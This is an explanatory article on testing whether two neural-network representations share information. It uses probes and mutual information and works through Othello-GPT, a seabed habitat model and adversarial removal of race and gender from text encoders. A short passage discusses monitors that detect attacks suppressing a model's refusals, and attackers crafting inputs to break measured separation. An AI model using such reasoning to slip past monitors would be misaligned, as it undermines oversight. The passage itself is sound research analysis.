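# How to test whether two learned representations share information

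## What it means for two representations to be separate

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. A representation is the list that the network computes at a chosen point, or part of that list. To find out what a representation contains, researchers usually train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts some property of the input from the representation, without changing the network.

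Researchers sometimes claim that two representations are separate. They may hold that a model's recognition of harmful requests is distinct from its tendency to refuse them, or that a text classifier retains no information about the author's race. A recent example is *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies two directions inside a language model that can steer its moral judgements. The order in which the two directions were applied affected the results less than it did for most of 100 random pairs, which the paper treats as consistent with "functionally independent computational pathways". This is weak evidence, because order mattered even less for about eight of the random pairs. It also bears on only one meaning of "separate", and distinguishing the meanings requires some probability theory.

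### Representations as random variables

A trained network with fixed weights computes the same vector every time it receives the same sentence, so any randomness comes from the choice of sentence. Suppose a researcher draws sentences at random from a collection and records two vectors for each, X and Y, perhaps from two layers or along two directions in one layer. Because the sentence is random, X and Y are random variables, and the usual statistical definitions apply to them.

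X and Y are independent when knowing one changes no probability concerning the other. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, state the condition in its standard form, that the joint distribution equals the product of the two separate ones:

P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) · P(Y = y) for every x and y.

An equivalent definition of dependence is more useful for thinking about probes. X and Y are dependent if and only if some function f(X) correlates with some function g(Y). A claim of independence therefore covers every pair of functions, including pairs nobody has thought to try.

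Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates*, break the dependence into pieces. They take the ratio of the joint distribution to the product of the separate ones, which equals 1 everywhere under independence, and under a technical condition they write it as

P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) = 1 + σ₁φ₁(x)ψ₁(y) + σ₂φ₂(x)ψ₂(y) + …

Each term after the 1 is a pair of functions whose correlation is σ, a number between 0 and 1. Independence means every σ is zero.

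Most published tests look at much less than this. Covariance measures whether X and Y themselves rise and fall together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average over inputs. For vectors there is one such number for each pairing of a coordinate of X with a coordinate of Y. The linear fit, R², comes from predicting Y by a weighted sum of the coordinates of X plus a constant, with the weights W and the constant b that make the squared error smallest:

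R² = 1 − E‖Y − (WX + b)‖² / E‖Y − E[Y]‖².

It is the share of the variance in Y that the regression accounts for, and it is zero exactly when all those covariances are zero.

Two directions at right angles give even weaker evidence, because the angle is a geometric fact that involves no data. If a representation has two coordinates that always hold the same number, their axes are perpendicular, yet each coordinate completely determines the other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which even random concepts were nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, so a small overlap between two directions is roughly what we should expect before learning anything about them.

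Mutual information takes in every kind of dependence. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average of −log₂ P(y), and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

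*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as how much better a predictor from a permitted class can predict Y with X than without it. The paper shows that R² and mutual information both measure this, but for different classes of predictor. If the class includes every possible predictor, usable information equals the mutual information. If it includes only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y.

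### Two small examples

Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Anyone who knows X knows Y. The average of X is 0 and the average of XY, which is X³, is 0 as well, so the covariance vanishes. The best straight line through the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is flat at height 2/3, and R² = 0. Since Y equals 1 two-thirds of the time, its entropy is

H(Y) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits,

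and none of this uncertainty is left once X is known. The mutual information is 0.918 bits, which is all there is to know about Y.

When predicting X from Y, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1 if Y = 1, and X is 0 if Y = 0. The average is 0 in both cases, so 0 is always the best guess by squared error, and no regression, even a deep network, can achieve an R² above zero. Yet Y removes 0.918 of the 1.585 bits of uncertainty about X, because it settles whether X is zero. A predictor that output probabilities and was scored on them would easily detect this information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) works through the continuous version, where a quantity M follows a normal distribution and the representation holds only M². No function of M² predicts M with a smaller mean squared error than a constant guess. The result of a test therefore depends on the score and the direction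 of prediction, as well as on the predictor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions.

For the other example, let A and B be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Whether A is 0 or 1, B is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so C is 1 half the time. A and C are therefore independent, with a mutual information of 0 bits, and the same is true of B and C. But A and B together determine C, so the pair (A, B) shares 1 bit with C. A researcher who checks a network's neurons one at a time would miss any property that the network stores in this way.

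A linear regression on both bits also fails. C has zero covariance with each bit, so the best linear prediction is the constant 1/2, and R² = 0. Adding the product AB as a third column raises R² to 1, because C = A + B − 2AB. This column is computed from A and B, so it changes the format without adding information. Even with an R² of 0, a linear classifier using only A and B can beat chance, because guessing 1 unless both bits are 0 gets three of the four cases right.

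### Why a success proves more than a failure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that when X and Y are independent, usable information is zero for every class of predictors. So if any predictor, however crude, does better with X than the best constant guess, X and Y are dependent. The researcher has to score the predictor on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to fit it, because a flexible predictor can memorise chance patterns in its training set. The margin also has to be larger than luck would produce on a test set of that size.

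A predictor can fail even when the representation contains the information it is meant to find. Su and Zhang list three possible reasons for failure: the information may be missing from the representation, the probe may be unable to extract it, or there may be too few examples to detect the effect. Their own experiment illustrates the third. They searched image representations for a drone's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from another object, and the largest positive correlation on unseen data was 0.080. They calculated that their test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.599, so it would probably have missed a real correlation of 0.3.

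More data helps with a small sample but does little for a weak probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues use the standard example of encryption. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader without the key or unlimited computing power learns almost nothing from them. Xu, Liu and Sutherland give an example without encryption. Copying the fifteenth decimal place of one normal variable into another, otherwise independent one makes them share a full decimal digit, about 3.3 bits, which is over three times as much as in the exclusive-or example. A method that relies on ordinary distances between points would need an impractically large number of samples to detect this dependence, while one that first extracts the fifteenth digit would detect it immediately. The size of the mutual information doesn't indicate how hard a dependence is to find or whether it matters.

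*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, is more cautious and notes that the probe may not be expressive enough. The more cautious view seems right. Ten linear regressions fail on the exclusive-or just as one does, so the weight of repeated failures depends on whether the probes could have found the kind of dependence that might be there.

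A successful probe shows that a representation depends statistically on the label in the dataset, but that label may be correlated with something else. *Representation in large language models* discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested for telling true statements from false ones. The probes did poorly on negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data. If so, the dependence is real, but it is a mistake to interpret it as a representation of truth.

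### Three claims that "separate" can make

Someone who calls two representations separate may mean that they are statistically independent. That covers every predictor anyone could ever build.

A weaker claim is that no predictor in a stated class, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain size trained on a certain number of examples, can extract information from one representation about the other. *Use and usability* (2026) stresses that "usable" is always relative to assumptions about the decoder. Researchers often choose simple decoders to approximate what the network's next layer could read, which is sensible if that layer is their concern.

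The claim that two representations are separate may also be causal, meaning that changing one leaves the other, or the behaviour that depends on it, unchanged. Su and Zhang make much the same distinctions, which they call encoding, decodability and use.

If two representations are independent, no class of predictors can predict one from the other, but the encrypted messages show that a class of predictors can also fail when the representations are dependent. The causal claim neither implies nor follows from either independence or failed prediction. Suppose a network computes C from A and B by exclusive-or. A and C are statistically independent, but flipping A while leaving B alone always flips C. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the opposite case, a tiny network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output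 copies the unit that holds the full sum. A probe can read i + j perfectly from its unit, but overwriting that unit does not change the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding in brains. Researchers could decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

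Orthogonal directions are useful in causal arguments. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analyses models whose representations are sparse sums of feature directions. It proves, under its assumptions about the model, that when those directions are almost orthogonal, intervening on one feature causes only limited distortion in the output. This does not establish whether two such features occur together in the data. The order test in *Rule vs. Consequence* also concerns what happens when somebody edits the network, and its result would be compatible with two directions whose values rise and fall together on every prompt.

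Different safety claims require different kinds of separation. If a developer says that training has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, then no attacker with realistic resources should be able to use that knowledge, and a failed linear probe is weak evidence of that. A monitor may catch attacks on a model's refusals by reading whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. This works only if whatever suppresses the refusal leaves the recognition intact, which is a causal claim. Statistical independence between recognition and refusal would be a bad sign here, since a model that refuses requests because they are harmful should show both together on ordinary prompts.

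### Separate on which inputs?

All of these quantities depend on the distribution of inputs as much as on the network. In the Y = X² example, Y equals X and R² = 1 if X takes only the values 0 and 1, but if X takes only the values −1 and 1, Y is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. In the exclusive-or example, if B is 1 only one time in ten, A alone predicts C with 90 per cent accuracy.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset. The same is true of a claim that two representations are separate, except that it must specify two locations. This is a problem for safety because attackers choose their own inputs. Separation measured on ordinary prompts does not guarantee separation on prompts that an attacker has searched for to break it.

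Two representations of one prompt also have a common source, but they can still be independent, just as A and B are independent parts of one input, the pair (A, B). The complete states of a language model at different layers, however, are necessarily dependent. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard decoder-only transformers, the usual design of language models, different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one. The complete state at one layer thus identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the state at every other layer. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a state, the reason is not missing information. A claim that two parts of a language model are separate can therefore be true only if it concerns something narrower than the full states, such as a single direction or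 a particular property, or if it covers only predictors of limited ability.

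## Low linear fit in a seabed model and a board-game network

Researchers often rely on a low linear fit to claim that two representations are separate. Sometimes the same paper contains evidence against that claim, as in the case of a recent model of the seabed off Colombia.

### Two encodings of the seabed

Benavides-Martínez, Portilla-Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *An Ecologically-Informed Deep Learning Framework for Interpretable and Validatable Habitat Mapping*, mapped seabed habitats in the Colombian Pacific. For each point on the map they had 33 measurements, 15 of them biogeochemical, such as salinity and nitrate, and 18 describing the terrain and the movement of the water. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. One branch of the network compressed each point's biogeochemical measurements to a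 single number, LE1, and a second branch compressed the terrain and water movement measurements to another, LE2. A clustering algorithm then used these two numbers to divide the seabed into 16 habitats.

The design was supposed to make LE1 and LE2 independent. Across 1,223 points their correlation was r = −0.276 (R² = 0.076). Benavides-Martínez and colleagues call this "substantial linear separation" and say it compares favourably with typical correlations of 0.15 to 0.35 in earlier work. However, 0.276 is in the upper half of that range.

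The same correlation is already strong evidence against independence. If LE1 and LE2 were independent, r would differ from zero only by sampling luck, and the usual test statistic is

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) ≈ −10.0.

The paper gives the p-value as below 0.001. The test assumes that the 1,223 points are independent, but neighbouring patches of seabed are related, so the evidence is weaker than a t of −10 suggests. A correlation of this size would still be significant at the 5 per cent level if the points carried only as much information as about 51 independent ones. A small R² with a small p-value means that the linear part of the dependence is small but very unlikely to be zero.

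It is tempting to turn R² into bits. For two variables that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, the mutual information is

I = −½ · log₂(1 − r²) = −½ · log₂(0.924) ≈ 0.057 bits.

That would be a very small amount, but nothing in the training makes LE1 and LE2 jointly Gaussian. With other distributions, the same correlation can occur with less shared information or far more. For example, X and X² can have no correlation and still share 0.918 bits.

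Benavides-Martínez and colleagues also calculated the maximal information coefficient (MIC), a nonlinear measure. Calculating it involves laying many different grids over the scatter plot. For each grid, the mutual information between a point's row and column is divided by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest value from any grid and lies between 0 and 1.

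The paper reports a MIC of −0.607, but MIC cannot be negative. The sign may come from Spearman's correlation, which measures whether two variables rise together in rank order. According to the methods section, the MIC values include directional information from that correlation. If so, the MIC here is 0.607, and the minus sign means only that LE2 tends to fall as LE1 rises.

Taken at face value, an MIC of 0.607 is large. The divisor is at least log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so the highest-scoring grid must have given at least 0.607 bits of mutual information between the two encodings, more than ten times the Gaussian figure. Some of this could be chance, because the best of many grids gives a positive value even for independent data. Comparing it with the MIC for shuffled pairs would help show how much. The paper interprets the result as moderate nonlinear dependence and plausibly explains it by noting,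 for instance, that light at the seabed depends on both depth and turbidity.

The training objective didn't require independence either. One of its terms penalised the average of |LE1 · LE2|, which is zero if every point has at least one encoding equal to zero. Suppose LE1 is 1 and LE2 is 0 on half of the seabed, and the reverse on the other half. The penalty is zero, but each encoding determines the other and r = −1. Unless one encoding is zero everywhere, a penalty of zero means the two are dependent, because LE2 must be zero wherever LE1 is nonzero.

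LE2 was also almost as closely related to the 15 measurements that only the other branch received (average MIC 0.411) as to the 18 that its own branch compressed (0.436). The two encodings have little linear redundancy, which may be enough for a habitat map, but they are not independent.

### The Othello board

In the seabed model, the linear relation was weak, but there appears to be a stronger nonlinear one. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed to find information that was almost completely present.

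In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played and had to predict a legal next move, and it failed 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it computed the state of the board in the process, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

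Linear probes had error rates between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer. This was only slightly better than the 26.7 to 28.9 per cent the same kind of probe achieved on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the trained network, but above 25 per cent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

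*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which repeats the investigation with seven language models, describes those linear probes as close to random, which is true only if "random" means the untrained network. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent, well above theirs, so the linear probes did find some information. Most of it was probably whether a square was occupied, which is easy to work out from the list of moves. A probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong on half of the 47 per cent, or 23.5 per cent, and the linear probes did little better.

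Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the reason for the board-game network's low linear fit by looking at individual neurons. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered moves. The network predicts moves for both players, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Nanda therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

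A little algebra explains why this made such a difference. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. With black coded as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

c = s · t.

This is the exclusive-or again, written with 1 and −1. If black and white move equally often, and a square is equally often "mine" and "theirs", c has zero covariance with both s and t. A linear probe that relies on s is right on black's turns and wrong on white's, so its correct and incorrect predictions cancel out. Nanda suspected that the successful nonlinear probes had extracted s and t and combined them.

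Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the new labels systematically. At the network's seventh recorded layer, a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was wrong on 0.4 per cent of squares, slightly better than the nonlinear probe for black and white. To check whether the network uses these directions, they pushed its internal state along the direction for "mine" or "theirs". Its predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

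In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) retested the same network to see how misleading the original black and white labels could be. With those labels, a linear predictor given only a summary of who had placed a disc on each square and when, ignoring all flips, got 76.8 per cent of squares right. Adding the network's internal state left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.7 per cent, so a researcher using these labels and a linear probe would have concluded that the network contained no information about flips. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", adding the internal state raised accuracy from 80.8 to 98.9 per cent.

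| Error rate (%) | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 20.4–23.1 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 1.7 (best layer) | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty | not tested | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Garg's nonlinear probes had fewer training examples, about 4,700 positions per square, which may explain their higher error rate.

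The network stayed the same, and only the labels and probes changed. Nanda and colleagues point out that what counts as linear can depend on how people describe the world. They imagine a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but distance squared linearly. A linear fit therefore depends on which quantity is used as the label, while mutual information is the same for both because each quantity determines the other.

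*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a later paper, draws a stronger conclusion than linear probes allow. It starts from a linear probe with 99.4 per cent accuracy, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and trains a second linear probe on what remains. The second probe's accuracy was 33 per cent, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the network has only one representation of the board. But a second copy that no weighted sum can extract would have given the same result.

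### A feature stored as a distance

Networks can represent features nonlinearly. A clear example comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition run by BlueDot, an organisation that offers courses on AI safety. The puzzle's network reads short texts and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether a text mentions food. At one layer, seven of the features are represented linearly and one is not. Entrants had to find the nonlinear feature and explain how the network represented it.

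The odd feature was whether the text mentions a country. One entrant's logistic regression, a linear classifier, identified it with 43 per cent accuracy, while a small nonlinear probe reached 96 per cent. Texts that mention a country lie near the middle of the points and the others lie further out on both sides, so any flat boundary has a mixture of the two on at least one side.

Some solvers described the exact shape as a bullseye in a plane, and others as a band across a single direction. In the second description, that direction roughly separates texts about food from the rest. The side of the middle a text falls on indicates whether it mentions food, and its distance from the middle indicates whether it mentions a country. The two properties were unrelated in the data, since each of the four combinations of food and country occurred between 365 and 386 times among 1,500 texts. Statistically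 independent features can therefore share a direction. Dependent features can also lie at right angles.

### Is linear access what matters?

A low linear fit would still be good evidence of separation, at least for practical purposes, if the rest of the network could use only what a linear probe can find. There is a serious argument for this, because neurons begin by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, and attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, begin by multiplying their input by matrices. Nanda describes neural networks as essentially a series of matrix multiplications with some nonlinear steps in between, and argues that linear representations suit them because a later component can then pick out any combination of features it needs.

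Linear probes have also succeeded in other cases. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can distinguish between legal and illegal moves in Othello-GPT, and between different kinds of illegal move. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists examples from language models, including simple linear readouts that recover something close to the next-word prediction from intermediate layers.

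Nonlinear probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a positive result from a sufficiently flexible probe may come from the probe's own power instead of the structure of the representation. In the extreme case, as Nanda notes, a probe on Othello-GPT could recover the list of moves and calculate the board from scratch.

This is a good reason not to say that the network itself calculated the board. But a probe that succeeds on new games still shows that the board and the representation are dependent.

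The first part of the argument is harder to dismiss, but it overlooks what happens after the weighted sum. Many networks next apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The following layer then adds up the results. Two such neurons are enough to measure distance from zero, and one is enough to compute the exclusive-or of two bits A and B:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

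A XOR B = A + B − 2 · ReLU(A + B − 1)

A linear probe can't read either quantity from the original numbers, but it can read both one layer later. The puzzle network is similar. The entrant whose logistic regression had 43 per cent accuracy on the country feature got 96 per cent with a linear probe on the next layer. Another entrant found that each of the most important neurons divides the plane along a line, facing outwards in a different direction, and that their sum approximates the distance from the centre. When the same entrant moved texts without a country towards the centre, leaving everything else unchanged, the network's answer switched to "country" in 82 per cent of cases, so the network was using a feature that a linear test would have missed.

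A transformer contains many blocks made of a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix. The nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues used have the same structure. A small nonlinear probe is therefore a better stand-in than a linear one for testing what the next block could extract. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between representing features linearly and accessing them linearly, and proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding even when the representation is linear. It also notes that a layer has far fewer neurons than features it could in principle read, which suggests that layers do more than extract features one at a time.

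A failed linear probe shows that a feature is absent only if networks represent all features linearly. Lee and colleagues call this assumption the strong linear representation hypothesis and distinguish it from a weak version, in which only some features are linear. Their survey includes counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They also stress that evidence that one feature is represented linearly does not justify assuming that another is.

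Quadratic probes, which add the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, are more powerful than linear probes but not arbitrarily powerful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes that rotating, stretching or shifting a representation should not change the answers a family of probes gives, and quadratic probes meet this condition. They would detect X² from X, the exclusive-or of two bits and the country feature with little extra computation. However, they would miss the exclusive-or of three independent bits, because it has no covariance with any of those squares or products.

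Linear tests are the right choice when the system that uses the representation is linear, such as a monitor that computes one weighted sum of a model's internal state and raises an alarm above a threshold. The seabed model instead has a clustering step that assigns each point to the nearest of 16 reference points in the plane of LE1 and LE2, so both straight and curved relations between the two encodings can shape the habitat map.

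## Race and gender hidden from text classifiers

Some researchers train networks to defeat probes, usually to stop a classifier that screens job or credit applications from using an applicant's race or gender. A failed probe is even weaker evidence of separation in these networks than in the seabed model or Othello-GPT, because only these networks were trained to make probes fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured how misleading a failed probe can be in such networks in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

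### An adversary and a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder, a small recurrent network, to turn each tweet into a vector, and a classifier to perform a main task using that vector. In one version the task was to predict whether the tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and in another whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions beforehand. They also trained an adversary, a network with one hidden layer, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector.

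The gender and age labels cover 436 Twitter users, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn and elsewhere. The race labels are less direct, because a statistical model had assigned them from users' locations and the words in their tweets. They mostly indicate whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English, used as a proxy for race. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that a random guess would be right half the time.

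Let x be a tweet, y its main-task label and z the attribute to hide. The encoder is h, the main classifier is c, the adversary is a, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large for confident wrong predictions. Training then has two opposing objectives:

adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), z)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(a(h(x)), z)

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements the minus sign. It leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The same update therefore improves the adversary and moves the encoder towards vectors on which the adversary does worse.

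In theory, adversarial training could make the vector independent of the attribute. If the adversary were the best possible predictor at every step, its average loss would equal H(z | h(x)), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the vector is known. An encoder that maximised this loss would minimise the mutual information between the vector and the attribute. In practice, the adversary is one small network that improves gradually while the encoder keeps changing.

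With race as the attribute and sentiment as the main task, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there, at 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker from scratch, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same training and test tweets. The attacker's accuracy was 56.0 per cent. With about 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference.

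The other settings showed the same pattern. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained only to predict the attribute, of an attacker on an encoder trained without an adversary, and of an attacker on an encoder trained with one.

| Main task | Attribute | Direct prediction (%) | Attacker, no adversary (%) | Attacker, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
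| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50 per cent in all four cases. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race and sentiment, but only about a sixth for gender, from 10.1 points to 8.5. Nobody could have detected this difference from the adversary's accuracy alone.

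Reusing the same training tweets also favoured the encoder, which had learned to hide race on them. When Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 tweets that were not in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent.

### Why the adversary failed

One possible explanation is that the encoder overfitted, and might have removed race from the training tweets without learning to remove it from others. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90 per cent of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10 per cent. The attackers' accuracy was between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent across the four settings, so the information was still present in tweets the encoder had trained on.

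A more likely explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary. Suppose one number in the vector is positive for one group and negative for the other. If an update reverses the sign, an adversary that has learned the old rule is wrong about everyone, although the number is as informative as before. A fresh attacker would learn the new rule. Real encoders probably change in more complicated ways, and this can't be the full explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving the adversary a head start and restarting it from random weights at intervals, but neither worked better than their other remedies.

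The other remedies were a larger adversary, a larger λ and several adversaries at once. For race and sentiment, five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, the best result obtained. With ten, the network could not learn the main task. Raising λ to 3 brought the adversary's accuracy within 0.1 points of chance, the closest of any setting tried for this pair in which the network still learned the main task. But the attacker then reached 60.2 per cent, the largest leak among those settings. An adversary's failure is therefore a poor guide even for choosing between two versions of the same method.

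Elazar and Goldberg point out that Li, Baldwin and Cohn, in an earlier paper on private text representations (2018), reported only the adversary's accuracy and trained no other classifier to check it.

### What 56 per cent is worth

An accuracy of 56 per cent sounds close to nothing, and for a single tweet it is. The attacker computes its guess from the representation, so the guess can't contain more information about race than the representation does. Race is worth one bit here because the two groups are the same size. If the guess is right with probability 0.56, the mutual information between representation and race is at least

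I ≥ 1 + 0.56 · log₂ 0.56 + 0.44 · log₂ 0.44 ≈ 0.010 bits.

This is a lower bound, since a better attacker might extract more. The 59.7 per cent accuracy on unseen tweets raises the bound to 0.027 bits, and the 63.1 per cent accuracy for race with the mention task gives 0.050 bits.

But people write more than one tweet. Suppose an attacker classifies 100 tweets by the same author and takes a majority vote. If its errors are independent, the number of correct guesses has a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of

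√(100 · 0.56 · 0.44) ≈ 4.96.

The majority vote is wrong when fewer than 50 guesses are correct, and 50 is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. If a coin flip settles ties, the vote is right about 89 per cent of the time. With 59.7 per cent accuracy per tweet, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

Errors on tweets by the same person are unlikely to be independent, because people repeat their favourite words and topics. In the worst case, the attacker is right about every tweet by 56 per cent of authors and wrong about every tweet by the rest, so voting leaves accuracy at 56 per cent. The accuracy for a real author's 100 tweets is probably between 56 and 89 per cent.

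There is some evidence that different attackers tend to classify the same tweets correctly. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race and sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker for each. If each attacker had been right on 56 per cent of tweets independently of the others, at least nine would have agreed on roughly 300 of the 10,000 test tweets. At least nine agreed on 946, and they were right about 776 of those. Words that appeared only in such tweets were rarer than words that appeared only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder saw these rare words too seldom in training to learn to remove what they reveal about the author's race.

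The leak was larger when race and sentiment were related in the training data, as they often would be in practice. Elazar and Goldberg built training data in which 80 per cent of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80 per cent of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. They tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not succeed merely by inferring group from sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5 per cent when the classifier was trained without an adversary and 60.6 per cent when it was trained with one. Larger adversaries made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy to as much as 69.4 per cent.

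### Removing a concept after training

Many later methods edit the encoder's output without changing the encoder. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE applies a linear map plus a constant to the representation, so that the edited vector has zero covariance with the label. Of all the maps that do this, LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least.

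For a yes-or-no label Z that equals 1 in a share p of cases,

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of the two groups. Zero covariance thus means equal averages. A short argument shows why this defeats linear predictors. A linear predictor gives each example a score w·X + b, and if the averages are equal, the average score is the same in both groups. With a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the average loss within a group is never smaller than the loss at the group's average score. The predictor would therefore do at least as well if it gave everybody that one score, which is a constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness.

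The guarantee covers the loss but not quite accuracy. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) slightly overstates it by describing LEACE as leaving no linear classifier more accurate than always guessing the larger group. In the exclusive-or example, the cases with C = 0 and C = 1 have the same average, but a linear classifier can still beat chance.

A much larger gap in the guarantee is that a nonlinear predictor may still perfectly separate two groups with the same average, as it can in the Y = X² example. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) sets the stricter goal of making the whole distribution of representations the same for every group, which is exactly what independence between the representation and the label requires. Its method searches for a projection that brings the distributions together. One version applies LEACE first, because the method's measure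 of distance doesn't explicitly force the averages to match.

How much information survives LEACE depends heavily on the model and the concept. Avitan and colleagues applied it to 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, then trained nonlinear probes to predict gender from biographies. The probes averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.9 per cent for always guessing the larger group. Accuracy was 88.9 per cent on one Llama model and no better than the constant guess on one Gemma model.

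Avitan and colleagues also tried removing the two directions in which the groups' variances and covariances differ most. This reduced average probe accuracy for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 69.3 to 56.3 per cent, close to the floor of 56.0. For gender, accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent. A method that equalises averages and a few variances can therefore leave most of the nonlinear information in place.

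### The best of ten attackers

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method, Obliviator, that tries to remove every kind of dependence between a representation and an unwanted attribute. It trains a small network to reduce HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, between the network's output and the attribute. The training objective also rewards keeping information about the original representation and, in one version, about the main task. A further step selects features that are informative about these but uncorrelated with the attribute, and the process then repeats on the result.

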